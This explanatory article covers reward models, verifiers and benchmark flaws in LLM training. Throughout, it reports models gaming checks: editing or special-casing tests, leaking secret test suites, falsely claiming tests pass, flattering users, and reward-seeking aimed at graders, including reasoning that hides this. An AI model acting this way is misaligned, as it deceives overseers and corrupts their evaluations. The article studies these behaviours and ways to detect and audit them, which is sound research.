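The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. We can't infer the rate among the other 362 from the audit, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and overly strict tests cause failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applied the audited sample's 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The sample is also poorly suited to finding tests that are too loose, since models would usually pass those problems.

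Strict tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and in its reasoning the model named both the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which classified 200 as broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

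Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate is for the whole public set. But neither review examined the 445 unflagged tasks in depth, so any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise the estimate. The two reviews also differed on how often tests were too loose. This was the engineers' most common choice of main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the full set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's count may be consistent with this, because it also included tasks that are too easy to pass. The best reported pass rate on the public set was 80.3%. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, at most 72.6% are sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones.

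### Training with a faulty verifier

If a verifier makes mistakes at random, the difference between the average reward for right and wrong attempts is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

When J is positive, correct attempts still get higher rewards on average, so training should move in the right direction, though more slowly. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was still 0.4.

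Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two corrections for known error rates. The backward correction replaces each reward with one that is right on average:

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

With the 3% false-positive rate from the invented example, an accepted attempt still earns 1, and a rejected one earns about −0.03. Wrong attempts that the checker accepts at random 3% of the time then earn zero on average, as they should. But a trick that always fools the checker still earns 1, so the correction doesn't protect against it.

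The forward correction adjusts the training updates and needs only the false-negative rate. Developers can estimate that rate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second checker. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points with real verifiers. When the reference answers contained the kinds of mistakes the model tends to make, the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates. Nobody had tested either correction against false positives that a policy could learn to trigger.

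Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such false positives by adding errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", OLMo3-7B learned to begin with that word but mostly kept reasoning correctly. Its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker. When the checker instead accepted any response containing "python", the model learned to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

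Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the policy already produced the trigger and whether responses containing it tended to be correct. The checker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. For example, a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct one did less damage than a checker that accepted them on only one side, although the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start.

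False negatives were less harmful in these experiments. When the checker rejected everything it recognized as English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the language detector by repeating English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Using the exact checker once every ten steps mostly prevented the stall. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing triggers. These were small models on a simple task with artificial errors, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other settings. Real loopholes don't always grow. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, loose MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests.

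### Why random rewards can appear to work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little to do with correctness. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, 13.8 with rewards for format alone, and 24.1 with rewards for incorrect answers. The conference version reports a gain of 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Gupta and Joshi note that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and that most of Qwen's gains disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

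Shao and colleagues blame clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the model. They argue that it strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such training activates memorized shortcuts.

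*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation, and Gupta and Joshi say that its experiments also found gains outside the Qwen family. The paper notes that Qwen-Math's starting score depends heavily on how the prompt is worded, so part of a gain may come from learning the expected format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rewarded OLMo-2 at random on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included a mathematics instruction, so the prompt itself can bring out useful behavior.

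The cause remains unsettled, but a rising score alone doesn't show that a verifier works. Developers should compare their results with those from a run using random rewards, and test more than one model family on problems published after the models' training data was collected. This research is especially weak on model variety, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

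### Tests that no honest solution can pass

To measure how often models exploit tests, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed coding tests to contradict the task descriptions. Some versions changed one expected result, and others required two different results for the same input. Models had instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the model had violated those instructions.

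GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result had been changed, but only 2.9% of the shorter programming problems. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, made comparisons always return "equal", or counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input. Zhong and colleagues evaluated finished models, so their results don't show what training produced this behavior. The models date from 2025, and the rates may differ for current ones.

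Cheating rates depended considerably on the prompt and the test set-up. When the instructions told GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests, its cheating rate on the short problems with contradictory tests fell from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, a similar change lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 end the task and ask for human help reduced that rate further, to 9%, but the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1's cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also hurt performance on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits without hurting that performance, though models could still write special cases for the tests.

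### How to audit a verifier

A developer should audit a verifier on outputs from the policy it will train, and repeat the audit as training changes those outputs. Competent people should first read random samples of accepted and rejected outputs. If they find no wrong outputs among 100 accepted ones, the true share of wrong outputs among those the verifier accepts is probably below 3%. On hard problems, most rejected outputs are wrong, so a random sample may contain few that were rejected by mistake. Readers should therefore also check problems that strong models always fail. The error rate on these selected problems doesn't apply to the whole set, as with the SWE-bench Verified audit.

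Next, the developer should add hidden tests that don't affect the reward. If the training score rises while the hidden-test score stalls, the policy may be exploiting the visible tests. The developer should check the new tests too. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak ones were defective and rejected the reference solution.

The developer should then test the verifier on solutions known to be bad, such as an empty answer, unchanged code, a correct program with one bug added, a program that returns memorized test values, and one that tries to overwrite the tests. The verifier should reject all of these and accept several correct solutions written in different ways. If a language model does the checking, the bad set should include meaningless text, because some models have accepted a response that was only a single colon.

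Repairs can take little work or money once the developer knows where the faults are. In one study, fixing the 18 worst MBPP test suites removed about half of the false positives. In another, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

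## Turning feedback into a training signal

Rubrics give scores and verifiers return a pass or a fail, so an RL algorithm can use their results as they are. A preference pair records only which of two answers someone liked better, so a developer has to turn the pairs into scores or choose a training method that works on them directly.

### From preference pairs to rewards

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward *r*. They then assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

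P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A difference of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and large differences give probabilities near 0 or 1. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking from paired comparisons. Zeng and colleagues derive it by imagining a labeler who perceives each answer's quality with random error and picks whichever seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability is exactly the sigmoid above.

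During training, the predicted probability determines the loss for each pair:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to the other)

If the model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, it predicts that A will win with probability sigmoid(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the labeler chose A and 1.17 if the labeler chose B. Training lowers the average loss by raising the rewards of chosen answers and lowering those of rejected ones. The size of the loss gradient for each reward is one minus the predicted probability of the labeler's choice, so it is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 0.69 if the labeler chose B. The model tends to assign wrong labels a lower probability, so each one usually affects training more than a typical correct label does.

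### What wrong labels do to the rewards

Suppose the true gap between A and B is 0.80 and a random 16% of labels are wrong. That is the rough error rate estimated earlier for OpenAI's contractors, and it is somewhat high here because the sigmoid already allows for some disagreement. Labelers would then choose A in 0.84 × 0.69 + 0.16 × 0.31 = 63% of comparisons. A reward model that fits those labels learns a gap of ln(0.63 / 0.37) = 0.53. The noise shrinks the gap by a third, but A still ranks first.

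Large gaps shrink more. With this noise, even an obviously better answer wins only 84% of the time, so the gap learned from direct comparisons cannot exceed ln(0.84 / 0.16) = 1.66. A true gap of 4 becomes 1.57. The reward model therefore understates how much worse a disastrous answer is than a poor one. A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the prediction, as Christiano and colleagues did with their 10% chance of a random answer. Here the prediction would be 0.16 + 0.68 × sigmoid(gap), and fitting it would bring the earlier gap back to 0.80.

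Labeler bias can make a reward model rank the worse answer first. Suppose labelers make no random mistakes but value length for its own sake, and B is the longer answer. If the extra length adds 1.0 to their judgment of B, they treat its reward as 1.4 instead of 0.4, while A's is 1.2. They then prefer B with probability sigmoid(0.2) = 0.55, and the reward model learns a gap of −0.2 between A and B instead of the true 0.8.

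In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues describe reward models that estimate a reliability β for each labeler and predict that person's choices with sigmoid(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two responses. A careless labeler's choices then affect the rewards less, but this doesn't remove a preference for longer responses that every labeler shares.

### Updating the policy

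Once a grader can score any rollout, RL can change the policy. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores

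| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Clipping limits this change token by token. Let *q* be a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. With a limit of 20%, the algorithm maximizes the smaller of

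*q* × advantage and clip(*q*, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. If a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 adds nothing to the objective. The updated policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, also clips its updates, but it uses an extra network to predict the expected score instead of taking the mean of a group.

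If every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences, so scores of 0.702, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.700 give the same advantages as 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. Suppose four versions of the coding session get the first set of scores, and only the top-scoring version falsely reports that all 42 tests pass. Its advantage is +1.73, although its score is only 0.002 higher than the others, and the update makes the whole message more likely, including the false sentence. The same arithmetic applies to a faulty verifier's mistakes.

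### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as, called the reference model:

objective = average reward − τ × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of ln(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model). It is zero when the two are identical. The developer chooses τ, which sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

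policy probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(reward / τ)

The result is sensitive to τ. Suppose the reference model uses some trick in one answer out of 10,000, and the reward model scores those answers 1.0 higher than all others. The best policy under the objective then uses the trick in 1.5% of its answers with τ = 0.2, and in 69% with τ = 0.1. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but a penalty that keeps the trick rare at one strength may be almost useless against it at half that strength.

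### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the policy:

reward = τ × ln(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when two rewards are subtracted. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives

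P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(τ × [ln(policy A / reference A) − ln(policy B / reference B)])

where "policy A" is the probability of answer A under the policy, and so on. The loss is again −ln of the probability of the labeler's choice, but training now adjusts the policy itself. At the start, the policy equals the reference model and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. If τ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the predicted probability rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach the 0.69 of the earlier example, the policy would have to make A about 3,000 times more likely relative to B than it was at first. Only the relative change counts, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less likely.

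DPO needs no separate reward model and no new rollouts, which makes it much simpler to run. But it usually learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, which may not include the policy's own mistakes. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared training on fixed data with training on fresh answers from the current policy. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model following instructions, the win rate against a stronger model was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with fresh answers as with fixed data. Using fresh answers also took more computation and time, and made training less stable.

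Two changes to the training method then closed the gap with fixed data. One periodically replaced the reference model with a recent version of the policy, and the other clipped token probability ratios, using different upper and lower limits. The modified method ran up to six times faster than training on fresh answers. It worked when the starting model already assigned fairly high probability to the fixed answers, so it does not make up for unsuitable data.

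The advantage of RL is not always large. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) started with a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. DPO had raised that policy's average to 60.3. PPO with reward models trained on similar preference data mostly reached about the same level. Only the best run beat it, even though the researchers tried many settings and reported the best checkpoint of each.

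### How weights decide the outcome

Developers often add several signals together. In a hypothetical example, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward, which measures quality, and 0.3 on a signal that predicts users' ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the user signal a weight of *w*, the candid answer's total is 0.8 + 0.3*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.9*w*.

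| Weight on users | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds one third. (If the two weights must add up to 1, the threshold for the user signal's weight is one quarter.) In a GRPO group with only these two answers, the winner's advantage is +1 and the loser's is −1, however close their totals are. Raising *w* from 0.32 to 0.35 would therefore reverse the training on this prompt. Thresholds differ between prompts, so across a dataset the share of prompts on which the flattering answer wins would rise more gradually as *w* increases.

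The threshold also depends on how much the primary scores differ. If the flattering answer scored 0.79 on the primary reward, it would win at any weight above 0.017. As a policy gets better at the main task, its answers may all score about the same on the primary reward, and a user signal with a small, fixed weight will decide more of the rankings. Something like this may have contributed to the GPT-4o failure, in which OpenAI suspected that newer signals had weakened the primary one. A signal's weight is therefore a poor guide to its influence. A better check is to rescore groups of real rollouts with one signal removed at a time and count how often the top answer changes.

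### Over-optimization

As training continues, the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the score can keep rising after quality has started to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) measured this effect. People could not label enough answers to track quality throughout training, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and recorded the gold reward.

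They used two methods of optimization. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward was close to

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n

d × (α − β × ln d) for RL

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. Their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at *d* = α / (2β) and falls to zero at twice that value. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. For RL, the gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that value. The researchers worked out the best-of-n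 formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

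They also showed why ordinary noise cannot fully explain the decline. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then on average

true gain = proxy gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy's score is a real gain in quality, so quality never falls as the score rises. Quality fell in the experiments, so the proxies must have had another kind of error, such as overrating certain answers that were rare in their training data but common after optimization.

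These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the coefficients have no direct use today. The pattern has held up in later work, including the rubric training by Mahmoud and colleagues. DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

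Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats training as choosing among answers of normally distributed quality using a limited number of comparisons. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

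√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If *K* is too small, the policy can't move far enough to use all the information in the comparisons, but if *K* is too large, there are too few comparisons to guide the policy and further optimization risks exploiting errors. The researchers conclude that *K* should grow with the logarithm of *M*, so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising *K* by about 2.3. The theory doesn't give the starting value of *K*, because that depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

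To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. When labels had no noise, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than that for steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only 40%.

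The trend persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. This supports the earlier arithmetic, in which noise shrinks gaps but keeps their order. The noise fell mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does the least harm. Aouad and colleagues did not test shared biases or human labels. They simulated RL by reweighting answers from the starting model, so they did not observe what happens when a policy learns to write entirely new answers.

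### What reward-model benchmarks predict

To judge whether a reward model is good enough before paying for a training run, a developer can use a benchmark that tests how often the model ranks a better answer above a worse one. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A separate category contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks that the model doesn't strongly prefer one correct answer to another.

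A reward model's score on the benchmark is a good predictor of its performance in best-of-n sampling. The researchers used each of 113 reward models to select among 16 answers from the same policy on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

Benchmark scores are a much weaker guide to how well a reward model will work in RL. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those with low scores led to worse policies. But among reward models suited to the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they had been trained from a different model than the policy or on different prompts than those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts, instead of using the published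 reward model.

Other work has found the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy twice, using Qwen3-14B as the grader in one run and RRM-32B in the other. The two graders had similar results on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests, however, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, while its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

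One reason is that benchmarks usually count every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless to RL and a few help, and it proposes scores that weight each error by the harm it does. These scores usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. Another reason is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while RL keeps producing new ones, some of which may exploit the grader. Developers can use a benchmark to rule out poor reward models, but to choose among the rest they need short training runs on their own policy and an independent check of the results.

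### Training on written feedback

Independent checks by experts are expensive, so a developer has to decide when to ask for them and what to ask for. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a procedure that uses expert critiques to keep repairing a cheap grader, the proxy, during training. The policy trains against the proxy until the expert's scores start to fall. Training then stops, the expert critiques some of the policy's latest answers, and the developer uses those critiques to update the proxy before training resumes.

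They tried it on two tasks that no program can check. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for alignment research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. For each answer, the expert wrote a detailed critique and gave a score from 0 to 100. The proxy was the same model as the policy.

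To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. They then measured what share of that improvement each method that used fewer expert judgments achieved.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
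|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| No training, only better prompts for the policy | 0% | 25% |
| Proxy with a rubric based on critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques, small budget | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques, large budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

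In the rubric method, a strong model read ten of the expert's critiques alongside the proxy's own grading and wrote new grading instructions. The researchers generated 10 or 20 versions, compared each version's grades with the expert's on several hundred answers, and averaged the grades from the best three. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 answers. If the average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation, the researchers updated the rubric. Most of the expert's work went into these checks and comparisons, and very little into the critiques behind the rubric. Nearly all of the improvement came before or just after the first update. On the experiment plans, rubrics did no better than the proxy with its original instructions.

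Few-shot prompting, which gives the proxy complete examples of the expert's grading, mostly failed. With five examples in the prompt, the proxy could agree well with the expert at the start, but the policy over-optimized against it sooner than against a rubric, and new examples did little to restore the agreement. The exception was stories, where separate examples for each prompt recovered about 35% of the improvement with around 5,000 expert judgments. The same approach did not help with the experiment plans.

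Fine-tuning the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. These proxies were harder to exploit, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples initially made the proxy agree less with the expert, so each run began with at least 3,000.

The critiques mattered more than the scores. A proxy that learned from critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both. When the researchers trained a story proxy on the scores alone, the policy began to over-optimize within 200 steps after every update, even though this proxy had as many expert judgments as the large-budget version. However, the score-only proxy also output a number without first writing out any reasoning, so some of the difference may come from the lack of reasoning and not from what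 the critiques contained.

A further test shows why the feedback has to continue during training. Ye and Benton trained a new policy from the beginning with the story proxy from each successive round. The proxies from the second and third rounds could produce the full improvement, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, could not. All three matched the expert's judgments about equally well on ordinary stories. The later proxies were better only on stories from a policy that had already trained for several hundred steps, so a test on the starting policy's outputs would have missed the difference.

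The researchers tracked agreement between the proxy and the expert by correlating their advantages across answers to the same prompt. The correlation helped them choose between similar proxies, but a clean estimate took about a thousand expert judgments. Agreement fell during training, fastest for the proxies that were easiest to exploit. The expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation stayed positive, so a developer can't rely on the correlation alone to decide when to stop training. Selecting answers on which the proxy was uncertain or disagreed with the expert worked no better than choosing them at random.

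The main caveat is that these experiments used a stronger language model in place of a human expert. Its scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points, but fatigue didn't affect it, and its critiques may have been easier for another model to learn from than a person's would be. The same model also gave the final scores, so changes that matched its biases would count as improvements. The experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

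The savings would be large if the results carried over to people. At fifty minutes per critique and $86 an hour, the figures used earlier for critiques of code, 150,000 judgments of stories would cost nearly $11 million. A twentieth as many judgments would cost about $540,000, still a lot for feedback on one kind of writing.

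## Checking whether the model learned the task or the grader

When an independent expert's scores rise along with the training score, the developer knows that the outputs are improving, but not why the model produces them. One model may have learned to do what its developers intend, while another has learned to infer what its grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, the two produce the same outputs and get the same scores. They behave differently only where the grader is wrong or nobody is grading.

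Suppose a developer gives the grader a coding assistant's session logs, and the assistant stops claiming that "all 42 tests pass" when it hasn't run them. It may have learned to report honestly, or only that this grader checks the logs. In the second case, the assistant could make the false claim again whenever it sees no sign that anyone will check.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is a reason for behavior, unlike reward hacking, which is a kind of behavior. A reward-seeking model chooses what to do based on what it believes its grader rewards. Here, "believes" means only that the model acts as if something were true.

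*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reward hacking and one of reward-seeking. In the first, a coding model might learn to mark difficult tests as skipped so that they can't fail. This is reward hacking, but it may be a simple habit that involves no notion of a grader. For reward-seeking, the researchers asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved during training) for a random odd number. Stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

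A reward-seeker may never hack, because doing the task properly is often the surest way to a high score. This makes such a model harder to find, and perhaps harder to correct. Penalizing a habitual hack should make the habit fade, but a reward-seeker may learn only that this grader now checks for that hack.

### Routine checks

Like hidden tests, a second grader not used in training can reveal over-optimization. Its agreement with the training grader is weaker evidence of success, since both may miss the same mistake.

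People should also read the highest-scoring rollouts, because successful hacks are concentrated there. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rollouts use an exploit and all of them score among the top 500. A random sample of 50 from the full set has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, while a random sample of 50 from the top 500 would contain about ten on average.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced models, found such exploits when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test suite. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*,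 the estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered neither figure reliable.

The developer can change details of a task that shouldn't affect the assistant's behavior, such as the name of the test folder or a sentence saying that tests will follow. If the assistant runs the tests less often when the prompt doesn't mention them, it may be responding to signs of grading. Detecting small differences takes many trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% in how often the assistant runs the tests, the developer needs about 200 trials of each version.

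The developer should keep some graders and some kinds of task out of training. If the model does worse only on the held-out tasks, it has probably learned quirks of the training tasks. It has probably learned quirks of the training graders if it does worse only under the held-out ones. If the developer keeps using the held-out tasks and graders to choose between training runs, the chosen model will fit them too, and they will no longer show whether the model learned the task.

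A capable reward-seeking model could pass all of these checks, since it would try to work out what each new grader rewards. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards doesn't solve the problem, because the model may recognize the test. When researchers gave GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the grader rewarded different code from what the user wanted, the model treated the contrast as a test and wrote what the user wanted.

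Reading the model's private reasoning helps, but it misses some cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of runs, the model took such actions without mentioning graders. Developers have a reason not to show this reasoning to graders, because if a grader scored it, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and keep the bad behavior. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their reasoning.

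### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, published a more direct test in July 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the researchers changed a model's beliefs about its grader and measured the effect on the model's behavior.

They did this by training the model on thousands of fake memos, news articles, papers and blog posts. A language model wrote these documents to treat an invented claim as true, such as that OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores for a certain style. The documents described only what the grader or another party preferred. If the documents had also shown AI models following the preference, the model under test could have just imitated those models.

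Changing one belief at a time did not work because the change could affect the model's other beliefs. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In early experiments, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored a style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

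The researchers therefore taught each model about two parties with opposite preferences. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law that they expected to have little influence. The preferences concerned three choices in Python code: whether to build lists with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. None of these choices has a correct answer, so a model has little reason to switch apart from the parties' preferences.

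For a feature *f*, such as comprehensions, one copy of the model learns that the grader prefers *f* and the other party prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* in the first copy − rate of *f* in the second copy

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be negative if the model followed the other party and near zero if it ignored both.

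Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, since a rate of 98% can rise by at most two points. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore converted each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), before subtracting.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets, including realistic programming exercises.

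### Breaking a promise

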